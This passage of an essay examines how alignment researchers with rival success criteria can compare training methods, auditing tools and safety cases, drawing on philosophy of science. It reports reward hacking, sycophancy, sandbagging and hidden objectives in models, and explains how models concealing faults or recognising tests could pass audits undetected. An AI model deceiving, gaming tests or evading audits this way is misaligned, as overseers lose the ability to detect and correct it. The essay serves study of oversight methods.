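Competition for credit still depends on a shared idea of what deserves credit. If Hanna's camp edits the journals and does not count a good interpretability result as a success, a team that switches to B gets no credit for it.

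### What disagreement fails to protect

The variety that Kuhn described eventually ended, because Kepler's revision gave astronomers who cared about accuracy a reason to change their minds. More results may not end the disagreement over A and B. As the two camps run more projects, Hanna's camp becomes surer that A is better (0.70 to 0.55) and Luis's becomes surer that B is better (0.60 to 0.40). If the camps have different aims, this is not a problem, because each has what it wants. But if the benchmark is the right criterion for everyone, a field that splits its projects equally will keep succeeding 62.5 per cent of the time when it could succeed 70 per cent.

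Wu and O'Connor think philosophers have given too little attention to drawbacks of this kind. These drawbacks are most serious in fields such as medicine, where doctors who keep exploring a bad theory harm their patients. Lasting disagreement also lets outsiders influence a field. Wu and O'Connor cite work by Holman and Bruner on how a company can do this when scientists use different methods. It can fund the scientists whose findings tend to suit it, and none of them has to be dishonest. An AI developer whose models did well on benchmarks could do the same by paying for more benchmark research. Other researchers might then think the field was adopting the criterion on its merits.

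Disagreement also protects a method only if some camp likes it best. Suppose we add two more methods, C and D, again with invented pass rates.

| Measure | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | 0.70 | 0.55 | 0.66 | 0.50 |
| Misbehaviour audit | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.62 | 0.55 |
| Interpretability check | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.57 | 0.35 |

A camp that uses the benchmark chooses A, and a camp that uses either of the other measures chooses B. No camp chooses C, although it comes within 0.04 of the best result on every measure. A company that did not know which measure to trust might well prefer C, but C would not be available if every camp had stopped working on it.

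Even a method with committed supporters may not get a fair trial, because they also need money and jobs to work on it. Šešelja (2026), in *Scientific Disagreements*, gives the example of continental drift. North American scientists did not tolerate research based on the theory, and she concludes that this disagreement set inquiry back.

The most serious problem is that funders can impose a single measure of success. Suppose Luis's camp depends on a funder that pays only for projects with good benchmark scores. Luis may still believe in B, but he will have to apply for money to work on A. After a few years there will be plenty of new evidence about A and none about B, as in Zollman's models, even though the researchers disagree as much as ever.

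Suppose several organisations each choose one criterion for all their projects. Each choice is independent, with a 60 per cent chance of being the benchmark and a 40 per cent chance of being the interpretability check. With three organisations, the chance that at least one keeps working on B is 1 − 0.6³, or about 78 per cent. With ten, it is over 99 per cent. It falls to 40 per cent if they merge into one project with one criterion, or if they stay separate but all copy the same influential organisation. A single funder is less dangerous if it deliberately supports methods that do well on different measures.

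### Ways of promoting diversity when criteria differ

Philosophers have found many mechanisms that can keep a variety of methods in use in bandit models, and Wu and O'Connor compare them as possible policies. Wu and O'Connor did not design the comparison for communities whose members define success differently, and some of the mechanisms are less useful in those communities.

| Mechanism | Effect when everyone has the same standard | Effect when criteria differ |
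|---|---|---|
| Fewer links | Misleading results reach fewer people | Useful news stops at people who have no use for it |
| Stubbornness or mild confirmation bias | Researchers keep testing a method after a bad run | Camps already keep their own methods, and stubborn members are slower to reconsider their criterion |
| Moderate distrust between groups | Groups explore for longer before they agree | Groups ignore data that they could have judged by their own criteria |
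| Ignoring marginalised researchers | The ignored group learns from everybody's results | The field may miss the only evidence for a neglected method |
| Secrecy in industry | Other researchers explore for longer, and companies learn from them | Outsiders cannot apply their own criteria to the companies' results |
| Money for exploratory research | Somebody tests the methods that look worse | Still useful, but the funder must decide what "worse" means |
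| Demographic diversity | Mixed groups conform less | Still useful, and may bring in new methods as well as new criteria |

Wu and O'Connor reject most of these as policies, even for a community with one standard. Ignoring marginalised researchers is unjust, and nobody should encourage scientists to reason badly. Limiting communication slows learning and can lead to polarisation. They instead recommend exploratory funding, rules that make companies share their research, and more support for marginalised researchers. All three remain useful when criteria differ.

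They make an exception for temporary isolation. Four teams on the Event Horizon Telescope project, which produced an image of a black hole, worked separately on the same observations with different methods before comparing their images. Because the teams had not influenced one another, the similarity of the images was good evidence that the images were right. Alignment researchers could do the same by having separate teams run the benchmark, the audit and the interpretability check on the same trained model before any team saw the others' results. This would restrict communication only about the tests, and only briefly, so useful news about methods would still reach everyone eventually.

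The case for making companies share their results is stronger when criteria for success differ. In a model by Wu, a small group learns from everyone's evidence but keeps its own evidence secret. The group tends to reach true beliefs more often than the others, who have less evidence and spend longer on inferior options. Wu and O'Connor would like industry to share its findings, perhaps after a fixed period so that companies still have a reason to do the research. In alignment, sharing only success rates would not be enough, because Luis needs results by his own criterion.

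Exploratory funding needs more adjustment. Wu and O'Connor start from rules for a single gambler, who usually plays the slot machine that looks best and occasionally tries another. A research community could imitate this by having a few laboratories always work on the less promising methods. Wu and O'Connor suggest giving these laboratories long-term grants, because expensive equipment and the need for retraining often prevent laboratories from switching methods. Since these researchers are less likely to make a discovery, fairness may also require extra rewards for them. But the funder can follow such a rule only if it knows which method looks best. Wu and O'Connor accept that scientists often disagree about this, and that a funder may then have no good way to decide how to divide the work.

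For such cases they suggest a lottery. The funder rejects proposals that are clearly too weak, perhaps accepts a few exceptional ones, and draws lots among the rest, giving better chances to the approaches it prefers. If each grant has a 60 per cent chance of going to A and a 40 per cent chance of going to B, a programme with ten grants will almost certainly support both. A programme with three grants has a 22 per cent chance of giving them all to A, so a small programme would do better to reserve a grant for B. A lottery leaves the choice of criterion open only if the first round does too, because a funder that rejects "clearly weak" proposals by their benchmark scores may exclude B before the draw.

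Disagreement does make one ethical problem easier to solve. Doctors should enrol patients in a trial only if they are uncertain which treatment is better, so they cannot ethically test a drug they believe is worse. Wu and O'Connor suggest that funders can respect this rule by supporting researchers who each prefer a different treatment. Luis's team can likewise work on B without believing they are giving anyone a worse method. The team should be more careful about releasing a model trained with B, because the people who use it may care about what the benchmark measures.

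### What it is worth to keep a second method

A funder who wants to protect B needs to know how much to pay. Suppose for now that A and B are the only methods. The funder thinks there is a 0.6 chance that the benchmark is the right criterion and a 0.4 chance that the interpretability check is. If she commits to one method now, the expected success rates are

$$\text{A: } 0.6 \times 0.70 + 0.4 \times 0.40 = 0.58$$

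$$\text{B: } 0.6 \times 0.55 + 0.4 \times 0.60 = 0.57$$

If she keeps both until she knows which criterion is right, she can then use A in one case and B in the other:

$$0.6 \times 0.70 + 0.4 \times 0.60 = 0.66$$

Keeping B available raises her expected success rate by 0.08 compared with committing to A, because there is a 0.4 chance that she will want B, and in that case it raises her success rate by 0.20. Economists call the benefit of being able to choose later an option value. She should keep B if the cost, measured in the same units, is below 0.08 for each later project. If the field will run 1,000 projects after the criterion is known, the benefit is an expected 80 extra successes. Running 100 projects with B instead of A in the meantime loses her only one expected success, because the two expected rates are so close. The salaries and tools of a second team are likely to cost more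 than that.

The option value depends on how unsure she is about the criterion.

| Chance that the benchmark is right | Best rate if she commits now | Rate if she keeps both | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.585 (B) | 0.630 | 0.045 |
| 0.57 | 0.571 (either) | 0.657 | 0.086 |
| 0.60 | 0.580 (A) | 0.660 | 0.080 |
| 0.90 | 0.670 (A) | 0.690 | 0.020 |

The second method, B, is worth most when she can hardly choose between the two. When she is 90 per cent sure of the benchmark, B is worth only a quarter of what it was at 60 per cent.

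The figure of 0.08 is also an upper limit, because it depends on two assumptions. The first is that she will learn the right criterion for certain. If a study will instead name the right criterion 80 per cent of the time, keeping both gives 0.626 and the gain falls to 0.046. The second is that B would otherwise disappear for good. If another team could revive B later from published papers, at a cost equivalent to 0.05 per project, she would have to pay this only if she turned out to need B. The expected cost would be 0.4 × 0.05, or 0.02, so she should pay no more than that to keep B going now.

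Kuhn's argument changes the calculation in the same way. If Luis's camp has a 90 per cent chance of keeping B in use without her help, her money makes a difference only in the other 10 per cent of cases, and protection is worth 0.008. If she controls all the money in the field and judges projects by the benchmark, the camp can't keep B in use without her, and the value returns to 0.08. A funder should therefore spend least on protecting methods whose supporters have their own money.

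Method C changes the result more than any of these. Committing to C gives an expected rate of 0.6 × 0.66 + 0.4 × 0.57, or 0.624, which is better than committing to A or B. C is therefore the best choice for a funder who has to decide today, even though no camp would choose it. Keeping A and B until the criterion is known still gives 0.66, but the gain over committing now is only 0.036.

If nobody will ever find out which criterion is right, there is no later choice to wait for, so the gain disappears. A funder who cares only about the expected rate should then choose A over B, or C if it is available. Splitting the projects equally between A and B gives an expected rate of 0.575, slightly less than A alone.

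A cautious funder may still want to hedge. If she uses only A, her success rate will be 0.70 or 0.40, depending on which criterion is right. If she uses A for one seventh of her projects and B for the rest, it will be about 0.571 either way. This lowers her expected rate by less than 0.01 and avoids the risk of 0.40. C is an even better hedge, since its worst rate is nearly as good (0.57) and its other rate is much better (0.66). Only someone with many projects can hedge by dividing them between methods. A company about to release one powerful model has to choose a method for training it, and using B on other models will not help if that choice was wrong.

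### Dropping only what fails by every criterion

These sums all depend on the probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, and Hanna and Luis would probably not agree on them. A funder could avoid the problem by dropping a method only if some other method does better on every admissible criterion. Decision theorists call such a method dominated. A does better than D on all three measures, so if those are the admissible criteria, the funder would drop D and keep A, B and C. Both camps can agree to drop D without settling their dispute.

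The rule protects the funder against choosing the wrong measure. As long as the right criterion is on the list, the rule keeps the method that does best by it, because no other method beats that one by that criterion. A funder who looked only at the benchmark would have kept only A. If the interpretability check then proved to be the right criterion, she would have a success rate of 0.40 when she could have had 0.60.

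But the rule may eliminate very few methods. If there are ten methods and the criteria rank them in unrelated orders, the average number that remain is as follows.

| Number of criteria | Methods that survive out of ten |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 2.9 |
| 3 | 5.1 |
| 5 | 8.1 |
| 10 | 9.9 |

A funder could drop more methods if the criteria tended to agree. Desai and colleagues found that safety benchmarks often do not agree, so a funder who counted each benchmark as a separate criterion might never be able to drop any method.

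Laudan and Laudan (1989), in *Dominance and the Disunity of Method*, argue that scientists in one field can use different standards and still reach consensus, once one theory does best by all the standards in use. They also use these differences to explain why some scientists take up new theories early. Their main example is geophysicists' acceptance of continental drift. Kaiser (1993), in *Philosophers Adrift?*, replies that the historical evidence does not fit this account and even weakens it.

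The philosopher Miriam Solomon proposed a related rule in her book *Social Empiricism*. As Rolin and Wray (2008) explain it in *Social Empiricism and Science Policy*, every theory with some empirical success deserves effort in proportion to its successes, and a field should reach consensus only when one theory has all the available successes. Oreskes (2008), in *The devil is in the (historical) details*, objects that arguably no theory has ever met this standard, not even plate tectonics, Solomon's own model case. According to Wesloh, in *The Devil is in the (Historical) Details*, Oreskes accepts that plate tectonics had many successes in the 1960s but points to some persistent features of the continents that it did not explain.

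Wesloh wonders whether Oreskes reads the rule too strictly, since Solomon wrote in 1994 that the winning theory needs only greater success than its rivals. But Solomon's 2001 book does require the winning theory to have all the successes. A better defence, which Wesloh also mentions, is that Solomon's goal was scientific success, not consensus, so a community could do well without meeting the standard. That defence works when a community has effort to spare. A funder who can afford only two methods has to drop some that are not dominated, and the rule doesn't help her choose which.

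Solomon wanted policy makers to make sure that influences such as peer pressure and respect for authority were spread equally among the theories with some success. Rolin and Wray's more practical objection is that policy makers cannot identify these influences. Dropping dominated methods is easier, because the funder needs only the results on each criterion.

Occasionally the rule may also drop something valuable. Wu and O'Connor imagine a drug that doctors stop prescribing and studying because it is worse than its rival, even though it would help patients greatly when combined with another therapy. Similarly, Method D does badly alone but might work well as one stage in a longer training process. A funder who suspects this can test the combination as a separate method before giving up on D.

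The greatest difficulty is deciding which criteria to allow. If the funder removes the benchmark, B does better than A, C and D on both remaining measures, so she drops everything except B. If she keeps all three measures and adds cost, she restores D as long as it is the cheapest. Someone who wants to keep a method can usually think of a criterion on which it does well, and an opponent can argue that the criterion is irrelevant. A committee drawn entirely from Hanna's camp or Luis's could therefore decide which methods survive before looking at any results.

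## Ways to build a success measure that all sides accept

Hanna's and Luis's camps would have less to argue about if both trusted the same measure of success. *Towards Alignment Auditing as a Numbers-Go-Up Science* (Marks, 2025) proposes one for alignment auditing, which is searching AI systems for hidden faults. Marks, whose team at Anthropic ran the hidden-objective audit, complains that alignment researchers have no agreed way to tell whether their work is succeeding.

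Researchers in some other areas of machine learning agree that a better score on their field's measure usually means progress. People who design model architectures try to lower perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts the next piece of a text. People who work on efficiency try to make models run faster. Someone could game either measure without improving anything else, but Marks thinks this seldom matters in practice.

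Marks thinks the lack of such a number hurts alignment research. Newcomers don't know what to work on, and nobody can tell which approaches deserve more money. A few prominent researchers decide what counts as important, although they disagree with one another. A team judges whether its project went well mainly by how people receive the paper.

### A score for auditing tools

Marks would score a tool by how much it helps an automated auditor. As in the hidden-objective audit, researchers would train a flaw into a model. An AI agent would then audit the model many times with the tool and many times without it. The tool would count as working if the agent found the flaw more often with it. Since an agent can start fresh each time, any researcher could rerun the test during a project.

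One of Marks's examples is model diffing, in which researchers compare two versions of a model to see what training changed. They mostly judge a diffing technique by whether its output looks right. Marks would instead test whether the technique makes an agent more likely to discover, for instance, that a model trained on insecure code has started to misbehave in other ways. He would use the same test for rival techniques, whose inventors currently each design their own.

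Marks's measure would give auditing researchers the shared payoff that bandit models assume. But it would score auditing tools, and Hanna and Luis disagree about training methods, so it would help them only indirectly, by leading to an audit good enough that both would accept its results on methods A and B. Marks claims only that his measure has the right general form. When he wrote the post in August 2025, researchers had one high-quality test model for open-ended audits, and he expected the tests to need updating as AI systems changed.

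### Whether a shared number helps a science

Richard Ngo, another alignment researcher, objected in the comments that "numbers-go-up science" is an oxymoron. He thinks great scientists develop new concepts that nobody can score on the old scale. Physicists after Galileo would not have known which number to improve in order to make later discoveries. Nobody could have listed in advance the problems in biology that Darwin's theory would solve.

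Ngo also rejects basing a science's measures on consensus. He thinks scientists make progress because they are accountable to evidence rather than to their colleagues, and that powerful new predictions validate a theory. He doesn't mind junior researchers being unsure what to work on, since the subject is confusing, and he believes a bad metric is worse than none because it misleads people.

Marks agrees about bad metrics but says he is defending only one particular metric. He replies that people can show an insight is real by solving a problem nobody else could solve, as atomic physicists did in 1945 when they built a far more powerful bomb. He adds that if Ngo's argument works, it counts against naming any concrete problem in advance, even one without a score.

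Marks has the stronger argument about tools. An auditor who finds more planted flaws has learned something useful, even without a new theory. But the bandit models partly support Ngo, because a community with one standard can drop a good arm all at once. A research programme that might eventually change what auditors look for would probably score nothing on Marks's measure for years. If the whole field had agreed on that measure, there would be no dissenting camp to keep the programme going.

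Fabien Roger made a more practical criticism. He thinks a given tool's success rate on a given planted flaw is usually close to 0 or 100 per cent, so a rise from 50 to 60 per cent matters little. He sees the valuable work as building models whose flaws no existing tool can find. Marks agrees that this is the hard part, and estimates that the model for the hidden-objective audit took one person 8 to 12 months of full-time work. He could now build a similar one in 1.5 to 3 months.

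### The experimenter's regress

An auditor's score on planted flaws is useful only if it indicates how the auditor would do on flaws that nobody planted. Physicists searching for gravitational waves faced a similar problem, which the sociologist Harry Collins described in *Changing Order* (1985).

In 1969 the physicist Joseph Weber announced that he had detected gravitational waves, which are tiny distortions of space predicted by Einstein's theory. He had hung large aluminium bars, shielded them from other disturbances and recorded their vibrations. Bars about a thousand kilometres apart seemed to ring at the same moment more often than chance would explain. Other groups built similar detectors and found nothing.

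To find out who was right, physicists needed to know whose detectors worked. A good detector would register gravitational waves if any were strong enough to detect, and nothing otherwise. But physicists were still trying to find out whether there were such waves. Collins called this circle the experimenter's regress. He argued that experiments alone could not break it, and that physicists also relied on one another's reputations and on one prominent critic's forceful campaign. By the mid-1970s nearly all of them had rejected Weber's claim.

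An alignment auditor faces the same circular problem. If an audit finds no deception, either the model is honest or the audit missed the deception. Telling which requires already knowing whether the model is honest, which is what the audit was supposed to establish.

The philosopher Allan Franklin replied in *How to Avoid the Experimenters' Regress* (1994) that physicists had broken the circle with good reasons, including calibration. They could apply a short electrical pulse of known strength to a bar and see whether the detector registered it. Weber's method of analysis was much worse at finding these pulses than his critics' method. Weber answered that real waves might have a different form from the pulses. The critics then analysed their own data by a method like his and still found no waves. Another point against Weber was that he had once reported simultaneous signals from his own detector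 and another group's when the two recordings were about four hours apart.

Collins did not think calibration escaped the regress, because it assumes that the artificial pulse affects the detector as a real wave would. Weber's agreement to the test left him less free to argue that his critics' detectors were unsuited to detecting real waves. Franklin's account of how the dispute ended is more convincing, since the calibration was one of several kinds of evidence that supported the same conclusion. But Collins was right that any calibration depends on this kind of assumption.

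In September 2010, a few members of the teams running the LIGO and Virgo gravitational-wave detectors secretly fed in an artificial signal. Their colleagues found it and prepared a paper about it before learning the following March that it was a test. LIGO detected real waves in 2015. The artificial signal was a fair test because Einstein's theory predicts in detail how a passing wave affects the instrument. Alignment researchers have no theory that predicts how a deceptive aim would affect a language model if it arose by accident.

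### Planted flaws and natural ones

Researchers plant flaws in models because they rarely know the truth about natural ones. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) gives this reason for using model organisms, which are models with a deliberately induced fault, and adds that natural cases contain too many other influences that experimenters can't control. It is unclear how far a tool's success with model organisms carries over to natural flaws.

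Current evidence suggests that how often a planted flaw is found depends heavily on how researchers planted it. With the best tool that Sheshadri and colleagues tested, their agent found the hidden behaviour in 86.6 per cent of runs when the model had learned it from invented documents and had the weaker training against confessing. Most of the tool's advantage disappeared with models that had learned from example conversations and had the stronger training against confessing. A natural flaw comes from neither procedure, so nobody knows which result applies to it.

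In *How to train your model organism* (2026), researchers planted gender or racial bias in models for clinical use. The more readily a model stated its bias, the better an agent was at finding it through ordinary conversation (correlation 0.79). An AI system that concealed a natural flaw would presumably not talk about it readily. Among the models with gender bias, one interpretability tool revealed less about those that kept more of the original model's conversational quality. This suggests that planting a bias clumsily can make a tool look better than it is, although a different measure of quality gave the opposite result for racial bias.

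A test set's designers also have to choose which flaws to include, and their choice can determine which tool performs best. Sheshadri and colleagues compared two agents, one that could only chat with the model and one that could also read summaries of the automated audit Petri.

| Planted behaviour | Found by chat alone | Found with Petri's help |
|---|---|---|
| Deferring to users | 17 of 64 runs | 41 of 64 runs |
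| Behaviour to do with animal welfare | 60 of 64 runs | 37 of 64 runs |

In a test set split equally between these two behaviours, the two tools would score 77 and 78 out of 128. Adding one more flaw of either kind would put one tool clearly ahead. If Hanna cares more about models that defer to users and Luis cares more about biases on particular subjects, they could accept every audit result and still want different test sets, so a shared score would move part of their disagreement to the design of the test.

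Ryan Greenblatt, who broadly supports Marks's proposal, worries that the test models may be unlike the AI systems that concern him most. Today's models are bad at keeping secrets, so simply provoking them works well. He does not expect that to work on the systems he worries about, so a field that chose its tools by their scores on today's models might choose the wrong ones. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a safety non-profit, raised a similar concern about tests in general, telling NPR in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is very difficult to ensure that results reveal much outside the settings tested.

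This doubt can make a clean audit much weaker evidence. In the earlier example, one clean audit made Petra 90 per cent confident, because she thought only 10 per cent of deceivers would pass. Suppose she took that figure from planted deceivers, and now thinks there is a 40 per cent chance that natural ones are different and that 90 per cent of them would pass. She then expects 0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.9, or 42 per cent, of deceivers to pass, and a clean audit makes her only 69 per cent confident. Testing another thousand planted models would not help, because she doubts that planted deceivers behave like natural ones.

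Researchers can reduce this doubt by making planted flaws more natural. For example, *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* describes a model trained only on examples in which the user was right and the model agreed. If the model then agrees with users who are wrong, it has developed sycophancy that the examples didn't directly demonstrate. Testers can also plant the same flaw in several ways and check whether a tool finds it each time. The more often the tool succeeds, the less likely it is to depend on a quirk of how the flaw was planted.

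Marks suggests testing auditors on natural flaws that have already been discovered. For example, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 exploited loopholes in its tasks, and OpenAI withdrew a version of GPT-4o because it flattered users. An auditor who had not heard of these problems should be able to find them. But this test covers only flaws that others have found. Nobody knows which flaws users overlooked in a released model, whereas researchers can measure how often auditors miss a flaw they planted.

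Testers can also make the situations more natural. In *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026), the auditor continues a record of a real coding session for several turns, instead of inventing a scenario that the model might recognise as a test. The sessions are public and come with no list of faults, so the auditor has no answer to check against.

### Estimating errors without knowing the answer

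*Measurement Challenges in AI Catastrophic Risk Governance and Safety Frameworks* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) recommends that AI companies borrow the social sciences' measurement models, which link something unobservable to observable data. One of the simplest measurement models comes from medicine. *Estimating the error rates of diagnostic tests* (Hui and Walter, 1980) showed how to check two imperfect tests against each other to estimate how often each is wrong, even when nobody knows the right answer in any single case.

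Suppose researchers put every model in a group through a misbehaviour audit and an interpretability check. Let π be the unknown share of sound models, and let a sound model pass the two tests with probabilities s₁ and s₂ and an unsound one with probabilities u₁ and u₂. If the tests err independently, the share of models that pass both is

$$\pi\, s_1 s_2 + (1-\pi)\, u_1 u_2$$

Similar equations hold for the models that pass only the audit, only the check or neither. The four shares add up to 100 per cent, so any three determine the fourth. Researchers therefore have only three independent numbers, which is not enough to work out five unknowns.

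| Result (invented) | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Passes both | 70% | 39% |
| Passes the audit only | 14% | 23% |
| Passes the interpretability check only | 6% | 9% |
| Fails both | 10% | 29% |

With group 1 alone, each camp can keep its opinion, because both opinions fit the data exactly. Someone who thinks the audit is never wrong can say that 84 per cent of the models are sound and that the interpretability check wrongly fails a sixth of those. Someone who thinks the interpretability check is never wrong can say that 76 per cent are sound and that the audit wrongly passes 58 per cent of the unsound ones.

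Group 2 consists of models trained by another method, which produces fewer sound ones. If each test has the same error rates in both groups, group 2 adds three numbers but only one unknown, its own share of sound models, for a total of six numbers and six unknowns. The results contradict the view that the audit is perfect, because the interpretability check would then have wrongly failed 17 per cent of the sound models in group 1 and 37 per cent in group 2, when the two rates should be equal. The view that the interpretability check is perfect leads to a similar contradiction.

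If sound models are more likely to pass than unsound ones, only one set of figures fits the results from both groups. Under those figures, 80 per cent of group 1 and 40 per cent of group 2 are sound. The audit passes 95 per cent of sound models and 40 per cent of unsound ones, and the interpretability check passes 90 and 20 per cent. Researchers could then calculate each test's diagnosticity. Passing the audit multiplies the odds that a model is sound by about 2.4, and passing the interpretability check multiplies them by 4.5. Marek and his colleague, who disagreed about whether the interpretability check could detect anything, would have an estimate to discuss, even though nobody had learned for certain whether any particular model was sound.

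The groups must differ in their share of sound models, since otherwise the second column would repeat the first. Real estimates would also be rough unless each group contained many models. When the method is applied to alignment, the most doubtful requirement is that the tests err independently. In Hui and Walter's example, doctors gave people two skin tests for tuberculosis. Both rely on the immune system reacting to material from the bacterium, so an infected person with a weak immune system may test negative on both.

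Suppose some models conceal their faults so well that they pass each test as often as sound models do. If group 1 is 60 per cent sound models and 20 per cent concealers, and group 2 is 20 per cent sound models and 20 per cent concealers, the results will be exactly those in the table. The method will still give 80 per cent sound for group 1 and 40 per cent for group 2, and researchers could not detect the mistake from the data. A third test would give them fourteen numbers for eight unknowns, and they could use the spare numbers to detect some kinds of shared error, but not to identify a model that looked sound on all three tests.

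*Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) proves a similar limit. Suppose 80 parts of a system's behaviour are aligned and 20 are misaligned in ways that routine checks miss. If an audit finds half of the 20, people will count 80 aligned parts and 10 misaligned ones and put alignment at 89 per cent, although it is really 80. Anyone who knows that the audit finds half can double the 10 and get the right answer. If nobody knows what share it finds, the 89 per cent is only an upper bound.

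The method is therefore most useful with tests that have different weaknesses. If both tests were conversational audits, their results would agree too easily, because the same model could recognise both as tests. An audit and an interpretability check are a better pair, unless the developers have trained the model against both.

### Safety cases

Rival camps can also agree on a criterion before they see the results, so that no team can choose whichever measure makes it look good. Suppose a useless method has a 10 per cent chance of appearing to improve each of five independent measures. The chance that it appears to improve at least one is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41 per cent. If the team has to name one measure beforehand, the chance that the method appears to succeed is 10 per cent.

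Engineers in dangerous industries write down such criteria in a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. AI companies have begun to adopt the idea. In 2024 Anthropic sketched safety cases for a hypothetical model that might be able to deliberately underperform on tests. On 28 September 2026, OpenAI proposed in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any reinforcement learning run, the stage at which a leading model learns from rewards. OpenAI called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and admitted that it would be hard to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power.

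According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, OpenAI wants developers to track how often models recognise tests, and to set levels at which this blocks further progress. Setting those levels in advance would settle when an audit has become too easy to recognise, which people otherwise tend to judge by whether they like the result. IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* reports that several senior managers, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, would review each case, and that any of them could veto the run. These managers don't need to share a criterion, because the run has to satisfy all of them, but the extra vetoes add little if they all come from one camp.

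The blogger thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, would therefore give vetoes to the board and technical staff as well. He thinks the guidelines would be a great improvement if OpenAI carried out all of them, but would still not amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. He also wants attempted misbehaviour to count as an incident even if safeguards stop it. By 18 November, OpenAI had said in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it had introduced safety cases and now required a safety review before a model moved from research to internal use or from internal use to public release.

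A safety case does not make people agree, but it can show them where they disagree. OpenAI has brought in Apollo Research to assess whether its models could secretly work against their developers. thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, lists the four claims that Apollo Research will examine:

- training did not reward subversion;
- strong tests do not provoke it;
- models have not attempted it during internal use;
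- monitors could detect the reasoning behind it.

The claims about tests and internal use depend on the one about detection, since a lack of observed attempts means little if nobody could have seen them. Marek, who doubts that a test can detect what it is meant to, would focus on the detection claim. Tove, who distrusts teams that check their own work, would want to know who collected the evidence. The publication terms might partly reassure her. OpenAI may remove confidential information from the reports but not findings that are merely unfavourable, and Apollo Research may explain how any removal affects its conclusions. Ines might accept all four claims but say they do not address what she wants from a model.

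Companies also have to agree on criteria with one another. Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks* quotes OpenAI's hope that international standards will provide "shared definitions of high-quality evidence". On 30 November, OpenAI proposed industry-wide limits on how far AI may surpass human abilities. Developers would have to demonstrate safeguards before crossing each threshold. News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that the company wants to set the thresholds partly by perplexity and to base the first on whether developers can reliably monitor a model.

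Perplexity was Marks's example of a number that researchers trust, but it works less well between rival companies. Suppose two companies' models predict a text equally well, each giving it a probability of 1 in 2³⁰⁰. If one company's software splits the text into 100 pieces and the other's splits it into 150, the first model's perplexity is 2³, or 8, and the second's is 2², or 4. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, accepts that perplexity values are hard to compare between laboratories and don't capture the gains from step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders can't verify the figures OpenAI has published, because they come from its internal code. Researchers within one company can tolerate these problems, but competitors who might have to stop work at a threshold have much more reason to dispute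 the number.

### Adversarial collaboration

People who disagree can design a study together, which the psychologist Daniel Kahneman called adversarial collaboration. The two sides agree on an experiment and write down in advance what each expects and which results would count against its view, often with the help of a neutral arbiter.

Petra, Jonas and Sofia, who disagreed about how often a deceptive model would pass an audit, could do this by auditing 20 model organisms. Petra expects two to pass, Jonas 18 and Sofia nearly all. If 17 pass, Petra should put the pass rate for deceptive models at around 85 per cent, and a clean audit would then raise her confidence in a model only from 50 to 53 per cent. If three pass, the result would count against Jonas and Sofia, but they could still say that models that became deceptive naturally would have been more careful. The three therefore have to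 agree beforehand on which planted flaws would be a fair test. If Jonas helps choose them, he can't easily call them unrealistic afterwards, much as Weber could object less freely after accepting the calibration pulses.

Such projects have had limited success in changing minds. Supporters of two leading theories of consciousness agreed on experiments that a neutral group carried out and published in *Nature* in 2025. The results contradicted some predictions of each theory, but neither side gave up its theory. For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), the Forecasting Research Institute brought together people who put the chance of AI causing an existential catastrophe by 2100 at about 20 per cent and people who put it at about 0.1 per cent. Weeks of discussion hardly changed either group's estimate. The organisers also found few questions whose answers by 2030 would bring the two sides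 much closer.

The narrower dispute about audits is more promising because Petra and Jonas can run their experiment now. Even if neither changed their mind about the method, other researchers could see whose prediction had failed. An adversarial collaboration would help Hanna and Luis less because they predict the same results but want different things.

### Which alignment research people can evaluate

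Some of these disputes are easier to settle than others, and the philosopher Joe Carlsmith offers an explanation. In writing about whether AI systems could take over alignment research, he sorts research by how people judge it. They judge "number go up" work by a score. In normal science, they also ask whether an experiment was well designed and what its results mean, but they can test their answers with further experiments or formal methods such as mathematical proof. In conceptual research, they can judge answers only by thinking and arguing about them.

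Carlsmith puts much of alignment research in the middle category, normal science, where people have a strong record. Biologists and physicists have made clear progress and reached wide agreement without relying on one score. He is more worried about conceptual work, such as identifying threats that nobody can test yet, because people have a poor record of settling disputes in philosophy, politics and long-term forecasting. Marks's proposal would move auditing from normal science towards "number go up" work. A safety case spans several categories because it combines experimental results into an overall judgement of risk, which Carlsmith regards as partly conceptual.

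He also points out that experts disagree about which existing alignment research is good. A company that wanted an AI system to do research at the level of the best human experts would have to decide whose opinion to accept. If Hanna's camp graded the system's work, the system might learn to produce research that Luis's camp considers worthless.

When people can't judge a piece of research directly, Carlsmith suggests that they examine the AI that produced it. To decide how far to trust the AI, they can study its internal workings and its behavior on problems where they can check its answers. They can also use experiments to improve their methods of checking, for example by testing whether breaking a hard question into smaller ones helps people judge the answer. This is another form of calibration, and it assumes that a system that works honestly and competently on questions people can check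 will do the same on those they can't. A scheming system might not.

Carlsmith is cautiously optimistic that researchers can build AI systems as good as the best human alignment experts without any major conceptual advance that experiments can't test. If he is right, the camps could postpone some of their hardest disagreements until they had better help. But he reports that some people think conceptual research is basically the only kind that matters, while others think it is basically irrelevant. The first group could accept every score that Marks proposes and still deny that the field had made progress on the real problem.
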